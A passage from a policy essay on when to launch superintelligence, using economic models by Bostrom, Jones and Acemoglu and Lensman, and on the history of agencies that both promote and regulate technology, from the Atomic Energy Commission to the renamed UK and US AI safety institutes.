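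If people value each year's wellbeing 1% less than the previous year's, reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about one year, rather than ten million years without discounting. Two people who both care about future generations could therefore end up in different camps because they discount the future at different rates.

In 2003, Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which extinction is bad only because it harms people who exist anyway. Someone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive. Bostrom works out that balance in detail in his 2026 paper.

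### Bostrom on people now alive

Bostrom compares the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching at once increases life expectancy when

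(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The threshold is a 97% risk of extinction. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. To find the best delay, Bostrom uses a yearly death rate of m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The present risk of catastrophe is p₀, and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate r. The expected years of life from a launch at time t are

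E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The part before the plus sign is the life people enjoy while they wait. The rest is the life they can expect afterwards, reduced by the chance of dying during the wait and by the chance that the launch goes wrong. The best launch time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if this is negative. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the resulting waits for many combinations, including these:

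| Risk if launched today | Safety work cuts risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow safety progress favours an early launch, because people would die waiting for little improvement. When progress is fast, the safety work is soon done and the wait is short.

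The constant death rate makes these waits too short. A rate of 1/40 is 2.5% a year, about three times the share of people who die each year. The average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most of the deaths come late in that period. Using 0.8% instead lengthens the wait for a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress from eight months to about eleven years. That overcorrects, because the people now alive would die at a rising rate as they aged. The true figure is between the two.

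Bostrom's other refinements matter less. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years. If people also value each extra year of life somewhat less than the one before, it rises to 8.4 years, and the launch still carries a risk of about 21%.

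Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after a superintelligent system becomes available, when researchers can study the system and use it to help them. Extra time is more useful then than earlier, so in many of his scenarios the best policy is to pause at that point for some months or a few years. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly run pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful developers or by becoming permanent.

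The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so on these assumptions they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable.

Several readers objected that counting only existing people decides the result in advance. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that existing people also want things that years of healthy life do not measure, such as happy lives for their children or a world that does not end. Other commenters thought that a failed launch could be worse than death, for instance if a few powerful people used AI to dominate everyone else forever. Haggstrom also thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble.

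Bostrom replied in the forum that he treats the person-affecting view as one voice in a "moral parliament", not as his considered position, and thinks its implications are worth knowing. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. This is a fair defence of studying the view, but it does not answer Haggstrom, because nobody could opt out of a launch that killed everyone the way a patient can refuse surgery.

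### Jones on wealth and long lives

Bostrom's gamble is mainly about years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk people should accept to become richer.

In Jones's simple model, society chooses how long to use a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by g and carries a probability δ of ending the world. It is best to continue until

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c)

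Here c is consumption per person, u(c) is the wellbeing it brings, u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from a little more of it, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at $40,000, so v(c) is about 6. If AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, g/δ is 10. People should then keep using it until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

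How rich that is depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra money stops making life better. Jones uses a standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

A larger γ means that the benefit of extra money falls faster as people get richer, and ū is a constant that makes living better than dying. When γ is 1, the logarithm of c replaces the fraction, and wellbeing can grow without limit. The best choice is then to use the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold at a total extinction risk of about one in three. When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and the best choice is 4.5 years of use, which raises consumption by 57% at a total extinction risk of 4%.

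Small differences in the estimated danger matter just as much. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is worth more than that, so society should not use the AI at all, even when γ is 1. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

His richer model avoids the need for such a figure. It treats extinction as a single gamble at the start and works out the highest risk worth taking:

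maximum risk = 1 − (welfare without AI)/(welfare with AI)

Jones compares ordinary growth of 2% a year with two AI scenarios, one in which growth rises to 10% and one in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. He also considers AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespan |
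|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For people with a γ of 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies only slightly more risk than fast growth does. Longer lives justify much more risk because they are, in Jones's phrase, "in the same units" as the risk of death. The prospect of curing diseases is therefore a much better argument for taking risks with AI than the prospect of riches. The simple model also implies that poor people should accept more risk for growth than rich people should, since extra money still improves their lives a great deal.

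In this model, more concern for the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones discounts the future much less and AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls. If AI also doubles lifespans, it rises above 90%, because every future generation would enjoy the longer lives. This result and *Astronomical Waste* seem to conflict because the two papers compare different choices. Jones's planner must take the gamble now or give up the longer lives forever, while Bostrom's utilitarian can take the same benefits later, at a lower risk, and lose only the time in between.

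Jones's model also treats extinction as no worse than the sum of the individual deaths. For one person, a 10% chance that everybody dies is as dangerous as an event certain to kill 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, since the 90% who survived the lesser disaster could rebuild. Jones accepts that this instinct could justify lower limits on risk. He also left out safety research and delay, and replies that his calculations apply once waiting can no longer reduce the danger. Houlden (2024) extended *The A.I. Dilemma* by adding the option of a pause, and after a later correction to the code, pausing was best in some cases.

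### Adopting a technology while learning about it

Bostrom and Jones mostly treat the launch as a single event for the whole world. But many technologies spread one industry at a time, so society can use them in some industries while it learns whether they are dangerous. The economists Acemoglu and Lensman studied this case in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024).

In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not have a disaster in store, and μ is the current estimate of the probability that it does. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate λ. Every quiet year is therefore good news, and the estimate falls according to

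dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

For example, if people start out 50% confident that a disaster is coming and λ is 10% a year, their confidence falls to about 27% after ten years without one and to about 12% after twenty.

When a disaster strikes, some sectors cannot switch back. A school system that has come to depend on chatbots might be unable to give them up even after learning that they harm students. Let η be the probability that a sector is stuck. Let Q₀ and Q₁ be the quality of the old and new technologies, g₀ and g₁ their growth rates, α the new technology's usefulness in the sector, d the damage it would do there after a disaster, and ρ the discount rate. A sector should switch when

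αQ₁ − Q₀ > μλη × [Q₀/(ρ − g₀) + (d − α)Q₁/(ρ − g₁)]

The left side is the immediate gain from switching, and the right side is the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage grows, so more sectors switch, starting with those where it could do the least damage. Adoption is usually slow at first and speeds up once a disaster is unlikely.

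Faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement also means faster-growing harm. Faster improvement also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay loses relatively little. The potential loss becomes enormous as the technology's growth rate, g₁, approaches the discount rate, ρ. This holds when the damage in a sector is at least as large as the benefit. In the early years, faster growth can still favour adoption because the new technology overtakes the old one sooner.

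Private companies would switch to the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. For example, a social media platform could profit from AI that floods a democracy with disinformation. Taxes tailored to each sector would correct this. If governments cannot set such taxes, they can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a disaster seems unlikely.

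The weakest assumption is that society learns at the same speed no matter how little it uses the technology. If people discover harms mainly through use, a slow rollout also slows the discovery. Acemoglu and Lensman reply that people can gradually recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption. That is plausible for disinformation, which researchers can study in a few places, but less so for harms that appear only when millions of people or machines interact. And if the technology keeps changing, ten safe years with a modest AI system are weak evidence that a much more capable successor will be safe.

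Another economist, Joshua Gans, finds that in many scenarios, making companies pay for harm after it happens works better than restricting them in advance. Liability lets people adopt useful technology while they are still learning about it. But it would work badly for the disasters that worry risk-focused actors most, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

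### Evidence, bargains and ways back

If the camps agree on tests in advance, the results may settle a dispute about probabilities. Bostrom models this with an AI system whose true risk could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. Each test fails with a probability equal to the risk at the time, and developers use the results to decide whether to launch or keep working. Testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years in one of his scenarios and lengthens it from 1.3 to 3.2 years in another. An optimist and a pessimist could both accept such a rule, since each expects the tests to prove them right. But the tests in the model can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they are useless if a company intends to launch regardless of the results.

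No test can determine how much a future person should count, or whether a sick person's hope of a cure outweighs a healthy person's safety. People who disagree on these questions need a bargain that reduces what each side loses under the other's preferred policy. One such bargain could draw on Bostrom's figures. In a scenario where AI is ready now and carries a 50% risk, he puts the best pause at 1.3 years. If medicine had already reduced death rates to those of healthy young adults, the best pause would be 6.3 years. Risk-focused actors who want more time therefore have a reason to support faster medical research, including research that uses narrower and safer AI, and benefit-focused actors could accept a longer pause in return. The old and the sick would benefit most from this bargain because waiting harms them most.

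Both camps also have an interest in keeping decisions reversible. In Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the expected loss disappears if η is zero, meaning that a sector can always switch back, so the sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is better than the old one. Requiring that older systems be kept running, or that a reliable way of shutting down new ones be tested, could therefore bring benefits sooner as well as limit harm. These requirements would not help if the first failure killed everyone. Restrictions can be hard to reverse too, and Bostrom worries that a temporary halt could become a permanent ban. *Radical Optionality*, an online essay on AI governance, argues that both optimists and pessimists have reason to build governance capacity now, before governments know how they will need to act. A government that can inspect laboratories and judge test results is better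 able to stop a dangerous project and to tell when it can safely resume.

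## Promotion and protection in one agency or in two

Governments need experts to inspect laboratories and judge test results, and while a technology is new, most of those experts work for whoever is developing it. Legislatures have therefore often told a developing agency to regulate its own programme. The agency must then both promote the technology and protect against its risks, which looks fair to both camps, but legislators rarely specify which aim comes first. Officials infer the priority from their budgets, the complaints they receive and the politicians who oversee them.

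The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power for twenty years, and its history is the main evidence for how combining the two roles in one agency fails. Congress split the AEC in 1974, but the International Atomic Energy Agency still combines promotion with inspection.

### Three duties for one commission

In December 1945 the physicist Alvin Weinberg told senators that atomic power could "cure as well as kill". Congress addressed the danger first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), gave the government a near-monopoly of nuclear technology and barred private companies from using it commercially.

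Walker and Wellock (2010) explain in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* that the reversal in 1954 came about because officials feared the Soviet Union would win a race to civilian nuclear power and gain allies by it. Officials also wanted to show that the science behind the hydrogen bomb could do some good. A shortage of electricity had little to do with the change. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the field to private companies and required the AEC to encourage them, protect the public from radiation and go on making nuclear weapons.

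Walker and Wellock conclude that one agency could not do all of this. Both were historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inherited the AEC's regulators, so they had some reason to approve of the later division. But they defend the AEC's staff, who in their view wrote careful rules from the best science of the time and never promised that accidents were impossible. On their account, the AEC thought growth more urgent than safety, but not more important.

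Nuclear power was growing slowly, which made its growth seem urgent. A nuclear plant cost far more than a coal plant, nobody expected quick profits, and by August 1955 only five companies or consortiums had announced plans to build one. The AEC was pleasantly surprised to get that many, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the agency for Congress, wanted more. In 1956 two committee members proposed that the AEC build six pilot plants itself, and the bill narrowly failed. The AEC preferred to leave construction to private industry, and each private reactor that got under way helped it fend off the next such bill.

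Officials faced no comparable pressure over safety, because preventing an accident is less visible than building a reactor. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would stop the technology before it could develop. Many safety questions also came down to judgment because there was so little experience with power reactors. Officials found it easier to assume that engineers would solve a safety problem than that companies would build reactors.

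The licensing procedure left room for this optimism. A company applied first for a permit to build and later for a licence to operate. The AEC could grant the permit while safety questions were still open, provided it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not endanger the public. This was a sensible way to handle designs that changed every year, but by the time the AEC decided on the operating licence, the company had already spent its money, and refusing would have embarrassed the AEC as well.

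### The permit at Lagoona Beach

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design that produces more fuel than it uses, at Lagoona Beach in Michigan. The site was within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers knew much less about breeders than about the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, told the AEC that it lacked the information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public.

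Meanwhile, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, was trying to convince Congress that industry was making progress. In June he told a House committee that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the advisory committee's doubts. The AEC refused to show the report to Michigan's governor. It offered a copy in confidence to the Joint Committee, which declined.

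On 2 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against. They labelled it "conditional", meaning that the company had to settle the safety questions before it could operate the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit in such circumstances, but thought that waiting "might delay a very important program". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), an advocacy group, says Strauss attended the ceremony while the application was still under review. By Walker and Wellock's dates, the AEC had issued the permit six days before the ceremony, though Strauss's promise to attend was itself damaging.

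Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, had his staff consider whether to divide the agency. They advised against it for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory body would struggle to recruit qualified people. They proposed instead to establish the advisory committee by law, publish its reports on licence applications and hold a public hearing on every reactor.

The AEC opposed all three ideas. Anderson therefore attached them to a bill the AEC and the industry badly wanted, under which the government would insure reactor owners for $500 million on top of the $60 million available from private insurers. The AEC accepted the reforms so as not to endanger the insurance, and Congress passed the package in 1957 as the Price-Anderson Act. Risk-focused legislators achieved more with this tactic than they had by protesting.

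The reactor, later called Fermi 1, had a partial fuel meltdown in October 1966 but released no dangerous amount of radiation, so both camps could claim to have been right.

### The cooling tests

By then orders for nuclear plants were rising fast. Utilities bought four in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50%, but its caseload grew by about 600%. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". The companies the AEC was supposed to encourage felt badly served too.

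The new plants were also far larger than any in operation. If a large reactor lost its cooling water, the fuel might melt through the containment building, the thick shell that engineers had treated as the final barrier. Safety now depended on emergency systems that would pump water back in, and engineers had very little evidence that those systems worked. The AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho to find out, but weak management, a change of design and a shortage of money kept delaying it. Despite complaints from its regulators and the advisory committee, the AEC made the shortage worse by moving money from safety research on existing reactor types to the fast breeder, which its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called "a priority national goal".

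In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests in which they heated a model core nine inches long, let its water escape and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the original break without reaching the core. A real core was 144 inches long and the surrounding pipes were quite different, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail. But nobody had expected it, and the surprise cast doubt on the methods engineers used to predict what would happen in an accident.

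The AEC tried to settle the matter quietly, keeping the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. In June 1971 it issued interim rules before its own task force had finished work. When the news came out, critics demanded a moratorium on licences and the closure of the 11 plants then running. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had formed two years earlier to protest against the misuse of technology, attacked the rules as vague, and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories had similar doubts. Public hearings on the cooling systems began in 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half. They produced 22,000 pages of transcript and put the disagreements among the AEC's experts on the front pages. The AEC then made a few small but important changes to the rules.

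A dispute over radiation shows that an agency gains little by being strict once people see it as a promoter. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at an AEC-funded laboratory, calculated that 17,000 more Americans a year would get cancer if everyone received the maximum permitted dose. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Most specialists thought Gofman and Tamplin greatly exaggerated the danger, since the whole country could not receive the dose allowed at a plant's boundary. The AEC still proposed to cut permitted releases about a hundredfold. Industry protested, and many critics doubted that the AEC would enforce the new limits.

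### Calvert Cliffs and the division

The critics had meanwhile found the courts a better forum than the AEC's own hearings. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, every federal agency had to consider how its decisions affected the environment. The AEC was short of staff and feared longer delays, so it did the minimum. It would rely on other agencies' environmental assessments, discuss the environment at a licensing hearing only if somebody raised it, and postpone even that until March 1971. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland.

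The petitioners won their case against the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in July 1971. Judge Wright (1971), in *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States AE Com'n*, wrote that the new National Environmental Policy Act "not only permitted, but compelled" the AEC to take environmental values into account. Until then the AEC had maintained that it had no authority over any hazard except radiation, and courts had agreed. The D.C. Circuit also ruled that the agency had to look for environmental costs itself at every stage, rather than "sit back, like an umpire" until opponents objected. According to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs*, the judges accused the AEC of treating the environment casually, not of ignoring it altogether, but the ruling meant reopening decisions made before March 1971.

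The court left the AEC free to decide that a plant's benefits outweighed its environmental harm, but the AEC now had to write down its reasoning, and outsiders could challenge it in court if it did not. Unlike dividing an agency, this remedy leaves the promoters in charge but makes them follow a procedure that their opponents can enforce.

James Schlesinger, who succeeded Seaborg that summer, declined to appeal. In October he told an industry audience that the AEC would no longer fight the industry's political battles and would act as "a referee serving the public interest". *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report by the Senate Committee on Government Operations, shows that regulation's share of AEC spending on developing and regulating civilian reactors was already rising, from 3.8% in the 1969 fiscal year to 6.9% in 1971 and 13.4% in 1973. Much of the correction therefore came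 before Congress divided the agency, and outside pressure probably contributed a good deal to it.

The senators thought it did not go far enough and called the regulators "weak and undernourished". In 1974 the regulatory side had 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 employees, and the development side still managed the research on reactor safety.

Both camps eventually wanted to split the AEC, for opposite reasons. Critics had compared it to a fox guarding a henhouse. President Nixon, facing the oil embargo of 1973, wanted an agency that could focus on licensing plants and do it faster. President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the research and weapons work. The latter became part of the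 Department of Energy in 1977.

The administration's first bill would have kept the old regulatory division intact under a new name. To make the separation real, the Senate committee added a research office, so that regulators would not depend on the promoters for evidence about safety. It also wanted a separate director for the security of nuclear material. An internal AEC study had called the protection of bomb-grade material in private hands "entirely inadequate", partly because reactor safety had received more attention. This suggests that one protective duty can draw attention away from another even in an agency that does no promotion.

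Regulators at the NRC had final authority over safety, which their predecessors had lacked, but they did not foresee the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979, a stuck valve and a series of operators' mistakes there melted about half of a reactor's core. The containment building held and very little radioactivity escaped, but about 144,000 people left their homes. Like the AEC, the NRC had worried mostly about large pipes breaking. Malfunctions similar to the one at Three Mile Island had occurred at other plants, but nobody had connected the reports. NRC (2014) credits the division of the AEC with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". After the accident, however, one survey found for the first time that more people opposed new plants than favoured them.

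Two later reforms directly followed disasters. From 1958, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to both promote aviation and keep it safe. FLYING's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* recounts that critics attacked this dual role after a ValuJet airliner crashed in May 1996, and that Congress had removed the promotional duty by October. In May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, the Interior Department's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010) announced the break-up of the Minerals Management Service, which had developed offshore energy, policed it and collected the revenue. The revenue office separated that October, and a year later the rest was split into a safety bureau, BSEE, and a bureau for energy development. Changing the law may not change working habits, though. Two decades after losing its promotional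 duty, the FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of those aircraft crashed within five months.

### The case against a separate regulator

An agency that only protects has its own bias, toward caution, because the public blames it for accidents but rarely for a power plant that was never built. If that plant would have replaced a coal-fired one, the decision against it also harms people, though they will never know that it did.

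A separate regulator also depends on political patrons. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues trace five decades of attempts to reform the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They describe its "near-death experience" in the 1990s, when senators threatened to cut its budget severely. The NRC responded with a new inspection system in 2000 that focused on the faults most likely to matter.

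In the following years, Congress raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds to prepare for a wave of new reactors. According to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (EIRP, 2026), the wave never came and the agency had to shrink again. This weakens the claim that regulators were the main obstacle to nuclear power, because the NRC had the money and staff to license reactors and the orders still did not come.

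The ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2, made the benefits of nuclear energy part of the regulator's instructions again. It required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include efficient licensing that does not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. It also reduced fees for developers of advanced reactors. The law did not go as far as the old dual mandate, which required the AEC to find companies willing to build reactors. The NRC only has to avoid obstructing such companies without good reason.

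President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, in which he accused the NRC of guarding against remote risks with too little regard for the drawbacks of such caution. The order set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. It also required the agency to revise its rules completely and to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk. The order called for shrinking the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose doubts the AEC had overridden in 1956, to the minimum required by law. That minimum exists only because of Anderson's amendment to the insurance bill.

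In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson. When federal funding lapsed that October, the agency suspended normal operations but said it would continue critical health and safety functions and designated activities such as those in the executive order. In December its staff completed the safety review for a construction permit for TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, well ahead of the original schedule.

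Benefit-focused actors can reasonably cite the TerraPower review as evidence that the NRC had been slower than necessary. It is much weaker evidence that faster reviews are equally good, because a mistake in a review may not show until the plant has run for years. The company also needs a separate licence to operate the reactor, so the NRC will have to judge a plant that has already been paid for, as the AEC did. Longstreth and colleagues recommend targeted reforms, which seems wiser than letting the agency's decisions be driven alternately by fear of accidents and fear of the president.

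### Ethics research on the promoters' budget

A government can also leave promotion with the existing agency and reserve part of the budget for studying the risks. In 1988 James Watson, the first head of the US Human Genome Project, committed the project to spending some of its funds on ethical and social questions. The National Institutes of Health set aside 3% of its genome budget, and Congress later raised the minimum to 5%. A fixed share appeals to risk-focused actors because the promoters cannot take the money back when budgets are tight, and the sum grows with the programme.

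Funding ethics research as a separate programme does not give the researchers any influence over the technology programme itself. *Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006) cites several critics who thought the genome project's ethics research had no means of affecting policy. In April 2003 the political theorist Langdon Winner warned a House committee against repeating that design for nanotechnology, since it would give ethicists their own programme and leave the laboratories' work unchanged.

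Congress tried to do better in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which became law that December. The act authorised $3.7 billion over four years and listed eleven activities for the national programme. Fisher and Mahajan find two of them hard to reconcile. One is "accelerating the deployment and application" of nanotechnology by private companies. The other is making sure that the people developing it consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns, including the possibility of artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity.

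The Act provides four ways of doing this:

- a research programme on societal concerns
- work on those concerns at the nanotechnology research centres
- the integration of such work with technical research "insofar as possible"
- public discussions, for example through citizens' panels

The first two resemble the genome project's arrangement, because social scientists could work near the engineers and write reports that the engineers never read. Fisher and Mahajan consider the integration clause a radical step, since it would allow societal research to change what the engineers make. They found no earlier federal technology programme that did this. But the Act does not specify who should do the considering or with what authority, and a research manager in a hurry can decide that very little integration is possible.

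The clearest sign of Congress's priorities was the House Science Committee's vote against an amendment that would have reserved at least 5% of the programme's money for research on societal and ethical implications. Five per cent of the full authorisation would have been about $185 million. John Marburger, the president's science adviser, nevertheless saw "an extraordinary level of interest" in these issues in Congress. Fisher and Mahajan leave open whether the Act was a prudent new way of developing technology or a clever way of getting it past a wary public.

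Promoting nanotechnology and protecting the public from its risks are compatible aims. Genetically modified crops had recently shown how much money public distrust can cost an industry, and Philip Bond of the Commerce Department recommended dealing early with legitimate ethical issues "as a business proposition". Benefit-focused actors therefore had their own reason to pay for risk research, but they also had a reason to stop once the public had calmed down, so a guaranteed share of funding for that research would have been useful. The National Science Foundation did fund two university centres on nanotechnology in society in 2005.

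### What counts as nanotechnology

Whoever runs a programme also defines its scope, and can exclude the version of the technology that carries the greatest risk. Eric Drexler, whose scenarios of molecular manufacturing had done much to make nanotechnology famous, accused the field's new leaders of doing this.

Drexler (2004) argues in *Nanotechnology* that the meaning of "nanotechnology" shifted twice. Researchers in many fields first stretched the word to cover anything with very small features, which let ordinary chemistry and materials science share in the excitement about atom-by-atom construction. Leaders of the resulting "funding coalition" then tried to narrow it to exclude atom-by-atom construction. He thinks they did this partly because they misunderstood the idea and doubted its promise, and partly because they feared that public concern about its dangers would threaten their grants.

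There is some evidence of lobbying. An earlier version of the 2003 bill called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final version called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. A 2004 article in The New Atlantis that takes Drexler's side reports that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted to a journalist that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The group's president dismissed the complaints as an elaborate fantasy and sent abusive e-mails to the law professor Glenn Reynolds, an ally of Drexler's.

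But many scientists rejected Drexler's proposal on technical grounds. The best known was Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Smalley argued that a machine could not pick up atoms and place them at will, because its "fingers", made of atoms themselves, would be too fat for the space available and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that assemblers would need no fingers and would instead hold reactive molecules in the right position, somewhat as enzymes do in living cells. Smalley answered that enzymes depend on water, which would rule out many of the materials Drexler hoped to build with.

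The physicist Richard Jones made a related objection in a comment at The New Atlantis. Cells do contain molecular machines, but these work on quite different principles from large machines because physics in water is so different at that scale. They are therefore poor evidence for the tiny cogs and gears in Drexler's designs.

A National Research Council committee reviewed the question in 2006. According to Drexler's summary, which the same magazine considered fair, the committee found that the analysis rested on accepted science, that calculation alone could not show whether the machines would work, and that experiments deserved support. By the end of 2009, no federal nanotechnology money had gone to such experiments.

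Drexler had a personal stake in the dispute, and the lobbying does not prove that fear of public alarm was the motive, since people who thought the idea worthless would also have wanted it out of the bill. Still, Smalley did complain in print that Drexler had "scared our children", which is an objection about alarm rather than chemistry. If the sceptics were right, a study would have cost little and helped to reassure the public, but if they were wrong, the programme had left out the form of nanotechnology that most needed risk research. Outsiders should choose the subjects of such research, because a programme's managers have an interest in the results.

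### Two renamed institutes

Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute in late 2023 to test advanced models and study their dangers. Neither institute could license a model or forbid its release. In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and changed the balance between promotion and protection.

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wanted it to concentrate on security risks, such as the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The AI ethics community lost more from this change than the AI safety community, because the institute continued to study how people might lose control of advanced AI. The institute acquired no duty to promote the industry, but it remained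 part of a government department that has one.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main federal contact for testing and joint research. CAISI was to help develop voluntary standards, check foreign systems for vulnerabilities and backdoors, and evaluate models for national security risks, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It was also to resist "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology by foreign governments.

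CAISI has a dual mandate, though a mild one while it has no power to license anything. Draft legislation in Congress would enlarge its role. Any bias would probably come from its reliance on companies for access to unreleased models, which it tests under voluntary agreements. This gives its officials a reason not to offend those companies. The companies also have a reason to cooperate, because a good result from a government laboratory reassures customers.

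Sometimes the same work serves both duties. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse than leading American ones and were much easier for attackers to hijack. The report was useful security research and also good publicity for American companies. An equally harsh report on an American model would be a better test of the agency's independence.

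## Offering access to benefits in return for restraint

A national regulator has no power over laboratories abroad. A government that wants another country to limit its use of a technology can make threats or offer something in return, most obviously the technology's peaceful benefits. States that want reactors, chemicals or computing power get help or trade, and in return they accept limits on how they use these things and let inspectors check.

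An exchange of access for restraint lasts only under three conditions. The supplier must be able to withhold the benefit from a state that breaks its promise. Someone must detect cheating early enough for a response. And the benefit must not itself give the state the weapon that the supplier wants it to forgo.

### An authority that never opened

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its scientists expected other countries to catch up within years. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a panel led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, how the world could control the new technology. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) quotes the central finding of the Acheson-Lilienthal report, that the industry needed to make atomic weapons could also raise living standards. A ban on the weapons would therefore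 leave in place most of the means of making them.

The panel did not think inspectors could enforce such a ban. If countries could lawfully run plants that made bomb material, inspectors would have to guess what each owner meant to do with it. The panel instead proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries and companies would need its licence for safer work, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. A dangerous plant run by anyone else would then be a violation, whatever its owner said about it. The panel also wanted the Authority to do research, because good scientists would not join a body that only policed others. Senator Anderson's staff later gave much the same reason for not dividing the US Atomic Energy Commission.

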